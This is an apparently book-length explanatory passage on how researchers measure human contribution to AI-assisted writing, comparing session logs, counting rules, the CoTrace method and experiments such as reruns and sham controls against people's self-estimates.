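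These objections narrow the conclusion. Self-reports can sometimes show that a person's beliefs about her influence are confused, and good questions can improve her estimate. But self-reports alone can't establish how large the gap is, or that there is none.

### When researchers already know the influence

Ratings are far more useful once researchers know how much influence people had. The researcher who reran Tom's request knows that his instruction hardly mattered, but she doesn't know whether he believed it did. He might have typed it as a formality, expecting the tool to mention health anyway. She has to ask him, because the log of his session doesn't record what he believed.

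She could then use ratings to test a remedy. Suppose she recruits 200 users like Tom, all with a ΔP of about 0.03, and shows a random half of them several letters written from the plain request before they rate their control. If those users average 3 out of 7 and the rest average 6, seeing the comparison has removed much of the illusion. She should also try it on users like Nadia, whose ratings should stay high. If their ratings fell as far, the plain letters would have made people feel less in control without making them better at judging whether they were in control.

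## What logs count as a human contribution

Researchers can check a user's account of her part in the work against a record of the session. A logged contribution is her share of the work, computed from that record under a stated counting rule. Different rules can give very different shares for the same session.

### What a session log records

The most detailed logs record every keystroke. In *CoAuthor* (2022), people wrote in a text editor and pressed the tab key to see five suggestions from GPT-3. The system counted a suggestion as accepted if the writer selected it, and all five as dismissed if she kept typing, clicked elsewhere or pressed escape. According to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), the *CoAuthor* log covers 1,445 sessions by 63 writers and records 13 kinds of event, such as inserting text, deleting text and getting a suggestion.

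Studies of chatbots log the conversation too. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, recorded each prompt and reply, along with the time and the state of the essay at that moment. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, saved the whole conversation and a copy of the user's text every five seconds.

Even a keystroke log doesn't show what the writer was thinking. If she reads a suggestion closely, takes an idea from it and keeps typing, the log lists the suggestion as dismissed. A two-minute pause could be careful reading or a phone call. The log also doesn't record work outside the tool, such as a conversation with a friend or a draft from another chatbot. Jo and Raghavan ran their editor in full screen and blocked text pasted from elsewhere, but few people work like that outside an experiment.

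These gaps matter more when AI does more of the writing. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie, 2025) argues that people who hand the writing to AI still plan and review, but delegate instead of writing. Planning and reviewing leave few keystrokes. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) likewise suggests that the human contribution may lie more in evaluating, selecting, rejecting and redirecting. Someone who reads ten drafts carefully and rejects nine has done real work, but the log could look the same if they had rejected nine carelessly.

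### Words typed and words kept

The simplest rule is to count how many of the final text's characters or words the user typed. This gives credit for composing sentences and requires almost no interpretation.

Two simple counts can give opposite impressions. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) reports that CoAuthor's writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions, which makes them sound dependent on the AI, but also wrote 72.6% of the text themselves. Both can be true because the writers asked for suggestions only about 12 times per text and typed a lot in between.

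Counting typed words can also mislead, because it gives full credit to a user who retypes a suggestion word for word and none to a user who spends an hour cutting a rambling 2,000-word draft down to a good 500 words.

Another rule measures how much of the AI's text survives editing. This sometimes gives too much credit for rewriting. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story experiment, 91% of the participants with AI asked for at least one complete draft, but they rarely kept a draft unchanged. If someone rewrites a chatbot's story sentence by sentence, the result can count as almost entirely human, even if the plot came from the chatbot.

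Park and colleagues tried to detect this kind of borrowing. They removed from the chatbot's replies anything the user had already said, since chatbots often rephrase what users tell them. They then searched the final essay for three-word sequences from what remained. Changing every third word of a paragraph would defeat that test, so they also used a language model to compare the meanings of the texts. But similar meaning doesn't prove borrowing, because two people writing separately about the same topic may make the same points.

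The count of three-word sequences also measures how much of the chatbot's text reached the essay, not how much of the essay the chatbot wrote. Suppose one user requests ten completely different 300-word drafts and submits one unchanged. She scores about 10%, although the chatbot wrote her whole essay. Another user requests one draft and uses half of it in a longer essay of her own. She scores about 50%, although she wrote part of the essay herself.

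*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of audio description (spoken accounts of what a video shows), counts not only words but also decisions about timing, playback and voice as human contributions.

### Ideas and requirements

A researcher can instead list the ideas in the finished work and credit each one to whoever mentioned it first. This rewards originality and gives the user no credit for an argument the AI suggested, even if she writes it up in her own words. But it unfairly favors a fast tool, because a writer who was about to make a point loses the credit if the tool suggests it first. Jo and Raghavan's story writers had up to five minutes to outline their story before they could use the AI, and an outline like that shows which ideas a writer already had.

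One way to measure contribution is to count requirements, which are conditions the result should meet, such as staying under 500 words or arguing for a particular policy, and credit each one to whoever set it. This rewards directing the work, so a user can score well while typing very little. But a plain count gives a request for British spelling the same weight as the choice of thesis. It also credits users for requirements that made no difference, such as Tom's instruction to argue that swimming is healthy.

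### How well the prompt predicts the text

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a measure from information theory. It compares how surprising a language model finds the final text with and without the user's input:

φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

Here *y* is the text, *x* is the user's input, and *I* is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. If a text has a surprisal of 100 without the input and 40 with it, φ is 0.6, so the user gets credit for 60% of the text's information.

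When human contribution is scored by how predictable the user's input makes the output, a user who pastes in a full draft for polishing scores high. In tests on news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts, scores fell as the input shrank from a full draft to a summary to a title.

Xie and colleagues also had three people judge which case in each of 1,500 pairs showed more human contribution. Their majority verdict matched the measure 95.93% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions defined human contribution as the share of information that came from the person's input, which is what the measure is meant to capture, and the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

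Text that doesn't matter can raise the score a lot. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) started with requests that gave only the title of a news article, then added eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", for the model to include. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, because the model is almost certain to produce the codes when they are in the prompt and would almost never produce them otherwise. In a smaller comparison, articles with the codes scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas.

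Amin and colleagues show that a text's overall score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by surprisal. In their example, an article has a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40, and the random codes added to it have a surprisal of 100 and a score of 0.95. The codes raise the overall score to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51. Few people put random codes in a prompt, and subtler tricks such as requiring rare words had little or no effect in pilot tests. But names, quotations and technical terms are also hard to guess and easy to copy, so an ordinary prompt can raise the score in the same way.

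The score also depends on which prompt is on record. The same articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.85 when the researchers scored them with the full prompt and 0.15 when they scored them with the codes left out of the prompt.

The record also doesn't show who wrote the prompt. Xie and colleagues scored the human contribution at 92.86% for one real editing request and 16.14% for one creative writing request. The editing request would have scored the same if the user had pasted in a draft by another chatbot.

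A transcript doesn't show whether the user wrote the prompt herself or copied it from another chatbot. Amin and colleagues call this the "provenance gap" and prove that no method can close it using the transcript alone. Suppose the user's contribution is 60% if she wrote the prompt and zero if another chatbot did. The transcript is the same either way, so any single estimate must be off by at least 30 percentage points in one of the two cases. They recommend relying on evidence of how the text was written, such as revision histories.

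### One essay, three shares

Suppose a student uses a writing assistant for a 500-word essay on whether her school day should start an hour later. She types 350 words and accepts the other 150 from suggestions. She came up with one of the essay's four arguments, about bus timetables. The other three first appeared in suggestions, though she put much of them in her own words. She also stated eight of the ten requirements the essay meets, including that it should argue for the change. The assistant introduced the other two, including that it should answer an objection.

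| Counting rule | Student | Assistant | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words typed** | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| **Arguments first introduced** | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| **Requirements stated** | 8 | 2 | 80% |

All three shares are correct. A teacher who wants to know whether the student can write a paragraph should look at the first, and one marking the originality of her arguments should look at the second. Averaging the shares to 58% wouldn't help either teacher.

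The researcher's smaller choices also affect the student's share. If the researcher counts the suggested arguments about sleep and about health as one argument, the student's share of the arguments rises to one in three. If the researcher leaves out four of the student's requirements because they concern only length and layout, her share of the requirements falls to four in six, or 67%.

### How CoTrace traces goals

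CoTrace, which Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, introduced, is a more elaborate way to count requirements. It represents each goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements. The outcome might be a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. Each requirement has to be something a reader could check with a yes or no. Language models then analyse the conversation in four steps:

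1. They split each message into single actions, such as asking for something or supplying code, and link each action to an outcome. Each action also gets a role: "shaper" if it proposes or changes what the work should be, "executor" if it carries the work out, or "other".
2. They list the requirements for each outcome and record which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. They look for actions that influenced each requirement. Influence is direct if the action states or changes the requirement, and indirect if it only supplies context that leads to it. Direct influence scores 4 or 5, and indirect influence scores 1 to 3.
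4. The program adds up the scores for each party and role.

In symbols, the contribution of party *p* in role *ρ* to requirement *r* is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

The sum covers every action *a* by that party in that role, and I(a → r) is the action's influence score. Adding the results for all the requirements gives each party's contribution to the outcome.

Suppose a user asks for a relaxed day, which leads the assistant to propose a rest stop after lunch. Her request scores 3 for indirect influence and the proposal scores 5, so she gets 3/8, or 37.5%, of the credit for shaping the requirement. She would get none if only whoever stated the requirement received credit. The assistant then adds a café to the plan and gets all of the credit for execution.

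The user's share depends on the chosen point values. If indirect influence were worth at most 1 point, her share would be 1/6, or 17%. Repeating a request can also raise her share. If she asked for the rest stop twice more and each request scored 4, her total would be 11 and her share 69%, even though the plan would be the same.

### What 638 conversations showed

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations that people had with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, humans made 75–89% of the goal-shaping contributions, and models did 96–99% of the execution.

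The models rarely set the overall outcome, but they contributed more to subtasks and most to individual requirements. In the part of the data that the researchers compared with other systems, chatbots created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. A user can therefore be right that she set the direction, even if she left many of the details to the chatbot.

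Autonomous agents, which can act without sending a message first, created only 5–18% of the requirements in the same kinds of task. This probably doesn't mean that they made fewer decisions. CoTrace counts only what someone puts into words, so it may understate the part played by an agent that acts without stating its decisions. In simulations, Kim and colleagues made assistants send a message before each action, and the assistants' share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of the increase may have come from decisions that the assistants would otherwise have made silently.

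CoTrace can miss human decisions for the same reason. One participant in the user study had chosen among the chatbot's options and complained that CoTrace "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

The conversations also used old models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Gemini up to 2.5 Pro, and the records for two of the platforms don't identify the model. The simulations used newer models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but models also played the users, so the simulations can't show how the human share has changed.

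### Can language models judge contributions?

The results from the 638 logs depend on labels from two language models, GPT-5.1-mini and GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These rates measure how often the items the models found were valid, not how many they missed. Most of the wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. Some gave the main credit to a user who had stated only a broad goal, when the chatbot had worked out the requirement.

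The results varied somewhat with the model used as judge. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet extracted the requirements, its links between actions and requirements overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 28%. Llama found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. When given the same requirements, Claude and GPT-5.2 ranked the conversations similarly by how much the user had shaped them (a correlation of 0.84).

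Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the labels. Even at an error rate of 30%, humans still did most of the shaping and models most of the execution in all 300 trials. The broad pattern is therefore fairly robust to random errors. These largely cancel out, but a judge's consistent bias toward the user would shift the shares in one direction.

### Why a share isn't influence

A log doesn't record what a user would have written without the assistant's suggestions, so a counting rule may credit her with text that depended on one. The student typed much of her paragraph about sleep herself, but she might never have mentioned sleep if the assistant hadn't. Bhat and colleagues found signs in their logs that suggestions influenced text users typed themselves.

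CoTrace tries to account for such cases by counting indirect influence. But its influence scores are a language model's estimates, based on reading the conversation, of which action led to which requirement. These estimates aren't tested by removing the action and checking whether the requirement still appears.

The information measure comes closer, because it calculates how likely the text would be without the user's input. But it compares the input with no prompt at all, so Tom would get credit for making the letter about a swimming pool, which a plain request would also have done. It is also based on the exact wording, so it doesn't show whether the letter would have made the same argument in other words.

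A short instruction can determine almost all of a text's content but count for little in a log. The student's instruction to argue for a later start was one of ten requirements. If she had typed "against" instead of "for", all four arguments would probably have been different. Yet she could still have typed 350 words, introduced one argument and stated eight requirements, so her share would again be 70% of the words, 25% of the arguments or 80% of the requirements. To find out how much that word mattered, a researcher would have to rerun the session with "against".

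## Comparing people's estimates with the logs

Researchers can ask a user to estimate how much of the work she did and check her answer against her logged contribution, although they can't tell from the log how much influence she had.

### Asking a question the log can answer

Suppose a researcher asks the student who wrote about school hours what share of the essay was hers, and she says 70%. Her estimate is exactly right if he counts words typed, 45 points too high if he counts arguments introduced, and 10 points too low if he counts requirements stated. If he chooses the counting rule after hearing her answer, he can make her look accurate, boastful or modest, so he should choose it before he collects any estimates.

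His question also has to name the unit that the log counts, as in "How many of these 500 words did you type?" If he asks "How much of this essay is yours?", the student could be judging by words, arguments or anything else she cares about.

*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of reading and writing with personalised AI, asked participants to rate separately how much they had contributed to the core ideas, the structure and the wording, and then to rate the AI's contribution in the same way. A researcher could compare each answer with a matching count from the logs, but the study averages each set of answers into one score, which mixes different units. The ratings also aren't percentages, so nobody knows what share of the wording a 5 on the scale stands for.

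The student should answer before she sees the log, or she may repeat its number. She should also answer before she hears her mark, in case people claim a larger share of work that went well. She should answer soon after finishing, because memory of who supplied what fades within days.

Asking people for ratings while they work can change how they work. In the essay study by Park and colleagues, participants had to rate their confidence and their trust in the chatbot before each new prompt. Afterwards, 19.2% said the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.

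### Signed error, absolute error and correlation

Once both numbers are percentages of the same thing, the signed error for one person is:

signed error = estimate − logged share

A positive error means that she claimed too much, and a negative one that she claimed too little. The absolute error is the size of the error without its sign. For a group of *n* people with estimates *e* and logged shares *l*, the averages are:

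mean signed error = Σ(e − l) / n

mean absolute error = Σ|e − l| / n

The correlation, *r*, measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the logged shares. With ē and l̄ as the two averages, it is:

r = Σ(e − ē)(l − l̄) / √(Σ(e − ē)² × Σ(l − l̄)²)

It runs from −1 to 1. These invented groups show why researchers need all three measures.

| Estimates (%) | Logged shares (%) | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
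|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 65 | +30 | 30 | 1 |
| 40, 80, 60 | 80, 40, 60 | 0 | About 27 | −1 |
| 79, 79, 79, 79, 79 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 65 | +30 | 30 | None, as the estimates don't vary |

Everyone in the first group claims 30 points too much, but the correlation is still perfect, so someone who saw only the correlation would think that these people knew their part perfectly. In the second group, one person claims 40 points too little, another claims 40 too much, and the third is right, so the errors cancel and the mean signed error is zero.

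The third group has the same two averages as the first, but its estimates are far less useful. Subtracting 30 points from each estimate in the first group gives each person's logged share. Doing the same in the third group gives 49% for everyone, so a researcher still can't tell who did more.

Another weakness of mean signed error is that it depends on which sessions researchers study. Suppose people have no idea of their share and all say 50%. Those whose logged share is 20% are 30 points too high, and those whose logged share is 80% are 30 points too low. Researchers who study only sessions where the tool did most of the work will find overclaiming, and those who study only sessions where it did little will find underclaiming, even though nobody is favouring themselves or the tool. The ends of the scale have a similar effect, because a person whose logged share is 95% can't overclaim by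 more than five points. Researchers need both kinds of session to find out whether people favour themselves.

### What writers mean by a percentage

People who give a percentage may be thinking of something the log doesn't measure. For *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 professional writers. Each wrote two passages of about 200 words in an editor where GPT-4, now an old model, suggested sentences on request.

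Most of the writers considered AI-assisted work authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged their contribution by "content gatekeeping", one writer's phrase for actively deciding what goes into the piece, rather than by the amount of text they wrote. Since they selected, revised and placed the suggestions, they often described themselves as doing most of the work.

Suppose such a writer types 90 words of a 200-word passage, accepts the other 110 from suggestions, and says the passage was 80% hers. Her answer overstates her share of the typing (45%) by 35 points and understates her share of the decisions about what to keep (100%) by 20. It isn't necessarily a bad estimate of either, because she may be weighing the two together. A researcher could find out by asking her to estimate each share separately.

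The order of the work may also affect people's answers. *PeerPen* (2026) examines AI-assisted writing for online mental health peer support. One participant, who favoured writing a response first and using the tool to strengthen it, called the collaboration "about a 50-50 effort". Two others felt they had only tidied up the system's text, and one of them would have preferred the system to tidy up theirs. The study suggests that who writes first matters more to people than how much each side writes, and a word count of the finished text doesn't show that order.

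In a study by Hwang and colleagues, writers wrote one passage with suggestions from a tool that imitated a sample of their own work, and another with suggestions from an ordinary version of the tool. Many believed that they had contributed much more with the ordinary version, because they had needed to revise its suggestions more. The logs showed no significant difference between the two versions in how often writers asked for suggestions (p = .904) or in the share they accepted (p = .790).

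The log counts don't show that the writers were wrong, because the counts and the belief are about different things. A writer can accept the same share of suggestions from both versions and rewrite more of what she took from one. The study was also small. It estimated a difference in acceptance of two percentage points, with a standard error of seven, so a real difference of ten points in either direction would not be surprising.

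At least two writers did use the versions very differently. One accepted 67% of the suggestions from the imitating version and 41% from the ordinary one, and the other accepted 71% and 20%. But the writers discussed the effects of personalisation after learning that one version was personalised, so their expectations of such a tool may have affected what they remembered.

### Private ratings and public bylines

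Sometimes people recognise that an AI wrote a text and still put their own name on it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, a study they ran with GPT-3 in 2022. They asked 30 people to post four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one card themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written card, chose another from three AI-written options, and accepted the last AI-written card unchanged.

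Participants tended to rate the three AI-written cards as belonging to the AI, on a scale from "me" to "AI". But for each of these cards, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned an AI in the author field. The ratings were closer to the facts than the bylines, so a researcher who treated the bylines as estimates of contribution would have found far more overclaiming than one who used the ratings.

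Participants also rated who had been in control of the content. They felt more in control when they could edit the card, but picking one of three cards did not make them feel significantly more in control than receiving a single card.

People may have left out the AI partly because the author field was blank. In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". For cards that people could not edit, 71 of 96 named the AI, compared with seven of 30 in the first study. The studies differed in other ways too, so the menu may not explain the whole increase. Even with the menu, people's sense that a card belonged to the AI was only weakly related to whether they named it as the author (rank correlation of 0.24). They named a supposed human ghostwriter more often (79 of 96), although an AI had written those cards too.

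Private ratings of ownership tend to be lower when people write less of the text themselves. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people felt less ownership of an essay or story when ChatGPT generated the content than when they wrote alone. But a difference between groups can't show whether anyone's rating was too high, because if everyone overclaimed by 30 points, those who wrote less would still claim less.

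Park and colleagues measured each participant's sense of authorship and use of AI text. The 302 participants had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. All were native English speakers who had used a language model in the previous month, and those who wrote the best tenth of the essays received a bonus.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt like the author and how much they had felt in control of the writing. The researchers compared these ratings with the two measures, described earlier, of how much of the chatbot's text ended up in the essay. One measure was based on wording and the other on meaning.

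They grouped people by how their confidence in doing the task alone changed. Confidence stayed stable for 171 people, fell by at least two points for 83, and fell and recovered for 33. The table shows how much these three groups differed. The statistic *H* grows as the groups' rankings move apart. Dividing it by 286, one less than the number of people in the three groups, gives the share of the variation in rank that the grouping accounts for.

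| | *H* | Share of variation in rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot's wording in the essay** | 12.65 | 4% |
| **Similarity in meaning to the chatbot's text** | 12.77 | 4% |
| **Feeling like the author** | 59.28 | 21% |
| **Feeling in control** | 25.93 | 9% |

People whose confidence fell used more of the chatbot's text than people whose confidence was stable. They also felt less like authors and less in control, which is consistent with their greater use of its text.

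The groups differed much more in felt authorship than in borrowing. Those who regained their confidence felt less like authors than the stable group, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they borrowed. With only 33 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Perhaps people judged their authorship partly by how capable they felt, not only by where the text came from. The way these things were measured could also explain the result. Confidence and authorship are both self-ratings from the same session, and such ratings often go together, whereas automatic measures of borrowed text are noisy.

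These comparisons don't show how accurate anyone was, because the ratings and the overlap scores have no common unit.

### Changing one's answer after seeing the log

Kim and colleagues had ten frequent AI users plan a trip with a chatbot and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they and the chatbot each contributed to shaping the goals and to carrying out the work. The participants then explored CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, which traces each requirement to whoever prompted it, and rated the contributions again.

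| Rating | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| **Own execution** | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Chatbot's execution** | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Own goal-shaping** | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Chatbot's goal-shaping** | −0.4 | 1.6 |

One column averages the signed changes in people's ratings, and the other averages the absolute changes. For people's own execution, the two numbers match apart from the sign, so nobody's rating rose. For their own goal-shaping, the average rating rose by only 0.2, but individual ratings moved by an average of one point. Across ten people, that means increases totaling six points and decreases totaling four. The average change alone therefore understates the analysis's effect on how people saw their part in setting the goals.

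Kim and colleagues describe the changes as a shift of nearly two points that reveals systematic miscalibration. This description fits people's ratings of their own execution, which all fell or stayed the same. The fall is also plausibly a correction, because chatbots did almost all of the execution in the 638 conversations they had analysed. But the description doesn't fit the goal-shaping ratings, which moved in both directions.

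A changed rating also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. The interface displayed numerical scores, and people may have anchored on them, adjusting their ratings towards the numbers they saw. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that participants' comments suggest they also relied on the requirements and explanations. Nine of the ten participants said that the tool helped them notice something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

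A control group could reread the conversation without any scores. If its ratings of its own execution also fell by 1.8, anchoring on the scores couldn't explain the drop. Another group could see the requirements and explanations with the numbers removed.

Ten people are too few to measure an average error precisely. The participants were also used to AI and to planning trips, so newcomers or people doing unfamiliar work might react differently.

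Outsiders can misjudge contributions even when they have the log. In a small study by the same researchers, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants read two students' conversations with a chatbot about an assignment and estimated how much each student had relied on it. After seeing CoTrace's analysis, they changed their estimates in three of the four cases. They said that reading the raw logs took a long time or made them focus on the beginning. They still disagreed about how the analysis should affect the grade. One gave a student 0, and the other left the same student's score at 100.

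### How often people turn to AI

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how often people use AI for simple tasks. They gave 498 Americans four tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was available just below the answer box. They asked a separate sample whether they would prefer to do such tasks alone or with AI.

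| | Said they would prefer AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier versions** | 20% | 38% |
| **Harder versions** | 46% | 57% |
| **All tasks** | 33% | 47% |

For five of the tasks, only 2.3% of people on average said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as people underestimating how much they use AI. But one group stated a preference and another group did the tasks, and nobody in either group estimated their own past use. Someone who would rather add two numbers herself may still try a chatbot below the question, and that wouldn't mean she had misjudged her past use. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, even if the person was only curious or wanted to check an answer.

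The researchers used separate groups so that people wouldn't feel bound by a preference they had just stated, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't examine individual errors. A match between groups could hide many errors. For example, if 47 out of 100 people predict that they will use AI and a different 47 of them use it, the predicted rate is exactly right even though 94 people predicted their own behavior incorrectly.

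A fairer test would ask people afterwards how many of the four tasks they had typed a prompt for, and compare each answer with that person's log. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), an experiment on reading poems, collected material for such a comparison. It recorded both whether participants reported using the AI's interpretation and what they copied and pasted from it, although the copying record would miss borrowed ideas. At work, people may also misjudge their use in ways that have little to do with credit. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes employees who felt they underused the AI assistant Copilot, and recommends checking such impressions against usage data.

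### Do people's errors favour themselves?

These comparisons don't establish that people consistently err in one direction. The clearest sign of overclaiming is that people rated their own execution lower after they saw CoTrace's analysis. In the experiment that tested memory a week later, people mistook more of the chatbot's ideas for their own than the reverse, but their errors about who wrote the sentences were roughly balanced between the two directions.

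People can also give AI too much credit. In another part of their research, Yu and colleagues used a hidden timer to measure how long simple tasks took with and without AI. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their prediction for working alone was fairly close, at 99 seconds against an actual average of 93.7, but they predicted 43.3 seconds with AI when the actual average was 86.2. Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed professional programmers down by 19%, contrary to expectations. These results are about speed rather than the share of the work AI did, but they make it hard to assume that people always underrate AI.

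Whether people overclaim or underclaim may depend on what they are estimating. A programmer working with a coding agent might think she wrote 40% of the changed lines and set 60% of the requirements, when her shares in the log are 5% and 80%. She would overclaim the lines by 35 points and underclaim the requirements by 20. If a researcher asked only for her share of "the work", she might average the two and answer 50%. The average of her logged shares is 42.5%, so she would appear to overclaim by only 7.5 points, and the researcher would miss both larger errors.

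## Experiments that separate felt control from influence

Experimenters have five main ways to separate felt control from influence. Each changes one part of the situation and keeps the rest the same.

| Test | What varies | What stays the same | What a gap looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sham control** | Whether the person's input has any effect | What the person does and sees | People feel about as much control when their input does nothing |
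| **Hidden assistance** | How much the machine quietly corrects | The goal, the controls and the instructions | Felt control holds steady or rises as influence falls |
| **Covert substitution** | Whether people get back what they chose | The choice and the questions about it | People accept the substitute as their own choice |
| **Random success or failure** | The verdict on the work | The work itself | People claim a larger share after a success |
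| **Rerun** | The person's input to the tool | The tool, its settings and the rest of the request | People think their input mattered more than the reruns show |

### Sham controls

In a sham control condition, a person's input appears to work but has no effect. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on what they compare the sham with. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) searched research on computer use for studies of placebo effects and found 27 publications. Eleven compared a sham with a baseline without one, and four compared a sham with a working system.

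Suppose people rate their control over the tone of an AI-written text at 3.0 out of 7 when they have no tone slider, 4.5 when they have a sham slider and 4.6 when they have a working one. Compared with having no slider, the sham adds 1.5 points of illusory control. The working slider adds only 0.1 points more than the sham, so people can barely tell whether the slider works. A study needs all three groups to measure both differences.

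In the card trick that Pailhès and Kuhn studied, people gave similar control ratings whether or not their cut decided the card. This is evidence that they couldn't tell the two cuts apart, but much weaker evidence that cutting made them feel in control, because everyone cut the deck.

In the third experiment, participants who saw through the trick reported less control than those who didn't, so the ratings did respond to what people understood. But the experimenter always knew which version she was performing, so Pailhès and Kuhn can't rule out that she behaved differently between versions. Experiments run in software avoid this problem because nobody in the room has to know whether a control works.

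AI tools also make it easy to hide that a control is a sham. A chatbot usually writes a different text each time, so a user who moves a slider that does nothing and asks for a new draft will still see a change. If she is looking for a warmer tone, she may well find the new draft a little warmer.

### Hidden assistance

Hidden assistance reduces people's influence without their knowledge. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, the computer ignored players' wrong turns, and the players felt more in control. The weakness of this design is that the same help both reduces control and improves the result.

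An experimenter could test whether felt control depends on how well players do or on how many of their commands take effect by comparing two versions of a game. One would ignore 40% of a player's commands, all of them mistakes, and the other would ignore 40% at random. If felt control rises in the first version and falls in the second, players are responding to how well they do. If it falls equally in both, they are responding to the lost commands.

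The same comparison would work for text. One tool could quietly drop the instructions that would make a letter worse, and another could drop the same number at random.

### Swapped choices and random verdicts

Covert substitution experiments secretly replace what people chose and test whether they notice. Wu's participants mostly didn't report it when a page showed them a chatbot answer they hadn't chosen. To interpret a detection rate, researchers also need to know how often people object to things nobody has changed. A writer who flags 60% of altered sentences and 50% of unaltered ones can barely tell them apart.

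In experiments with random success or failure, people finish their work, and then the experimenter tells a random half that their work did well and the other half that it did badly. Experimenters usually ask what share of the work people claim, but they can also ask about control. Suppose the people told they did well rate their control over the text at 5.5 out of 7, and the others rate theirs at 4.5. Their influence can't explain the one-point difference, because the text was complete before anyone heard how it did.

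### Rerunning the request

The rerun test, which distinguished Nadia's case from Tom's, measures actual influence directly. Suppose another user asks a chatbot for an essay about working from home and tells it to argue that staff should choose where they work. The chatbot does so, and she rates her control over the essay's thesis at 6 out of 7. A researcher then sends her full request to the same chatbot 20 times, and sends it another 20 times without the instruction about the thesis.

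| | Essays that argue her thesis | Essays that don't |
|---|---|---|
| **With her instruction** | 15 | 5 |
| **Bare task** | 13 | 7 |

The estimated influence of the instruction is:

15/20 − 13/20 = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10

The researcher has to keep the model version, settings and attached files the same across runs. A chatbot that retains earlier conversations is a particular problem, because it may draw on them to support the user's opinion even in runs without her instruction. Her instruction would then seem to matter less than it did.

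Twenty runs per batch leave a lot to luck. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.75 × 0.25/20 + 0.65 × 0.35/20) ≈ 0.14

A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38, so her instruction may have made no difference or a moderate one. But even in this small test, 13 of the 20 runs without the instruction took her side, which is strong evidence against the belief that the essay would hardly ever have done so unless she asked.

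To narrow the interval to about 0.05 either side, the researcher would need roughly 640 runs of each kind. That would give a precise estimate for one user's request but no information about anyone else's. Spreading the same runs over 32 users, with 20 of each kind per user, would give a poor estimate for each person but a much more useful estimate of the average influence such users have.

### Compared with which request?

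The researcher could also use the opposite instruction, rather than the bare task, as the baseline. Suppose she sends 20 requests that tell the chatbot to argue that staff should work in the office, and only one of those essays argues the user's thesis. Against this baseline, the user's influence is 0.75 − 0.05, or 0.70.

Both figures are correct. The 0.10 measures how much her instruction added to what the tool tended to write anyway, and the 0.70 measures how much depended on which side she asked for. Her rating of 6 was reasonable if she meant that she could have had the opposite essay, but not if she meant that the thesis was hers and the tool wouldn't have come up with it.

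Researchers should therefore choose the baseline before they see the results, and name it when they ask users to predict them.

The baseline also limits how large the influence can be. When the task alone produces the thesis 65% of the time, an instruction can add at most 35 percentage points. A user who wants what the tool does by default therefore has little influence by this measure, however clearly she writes.

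### Why later turns are harder

A researcher can easily rerun a first request because nothing comes before it, but later messages respond to what the chatbot has just written. Suppose a user states her thesis in her second message and writes "Make the second argument shorter" in her third. If the researcher removes the second message, the chatbot writes a different essay, and the third message then applies to a different argument, or to one that was already short.

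One solution is to keep the real conversation up to a given message and regenerate only the next reply, with and without that message. This measures the message's immediate effect. The result can be misleading if the user had already made the same point, because removing a repetition changes little even when the point itself determined the reply.

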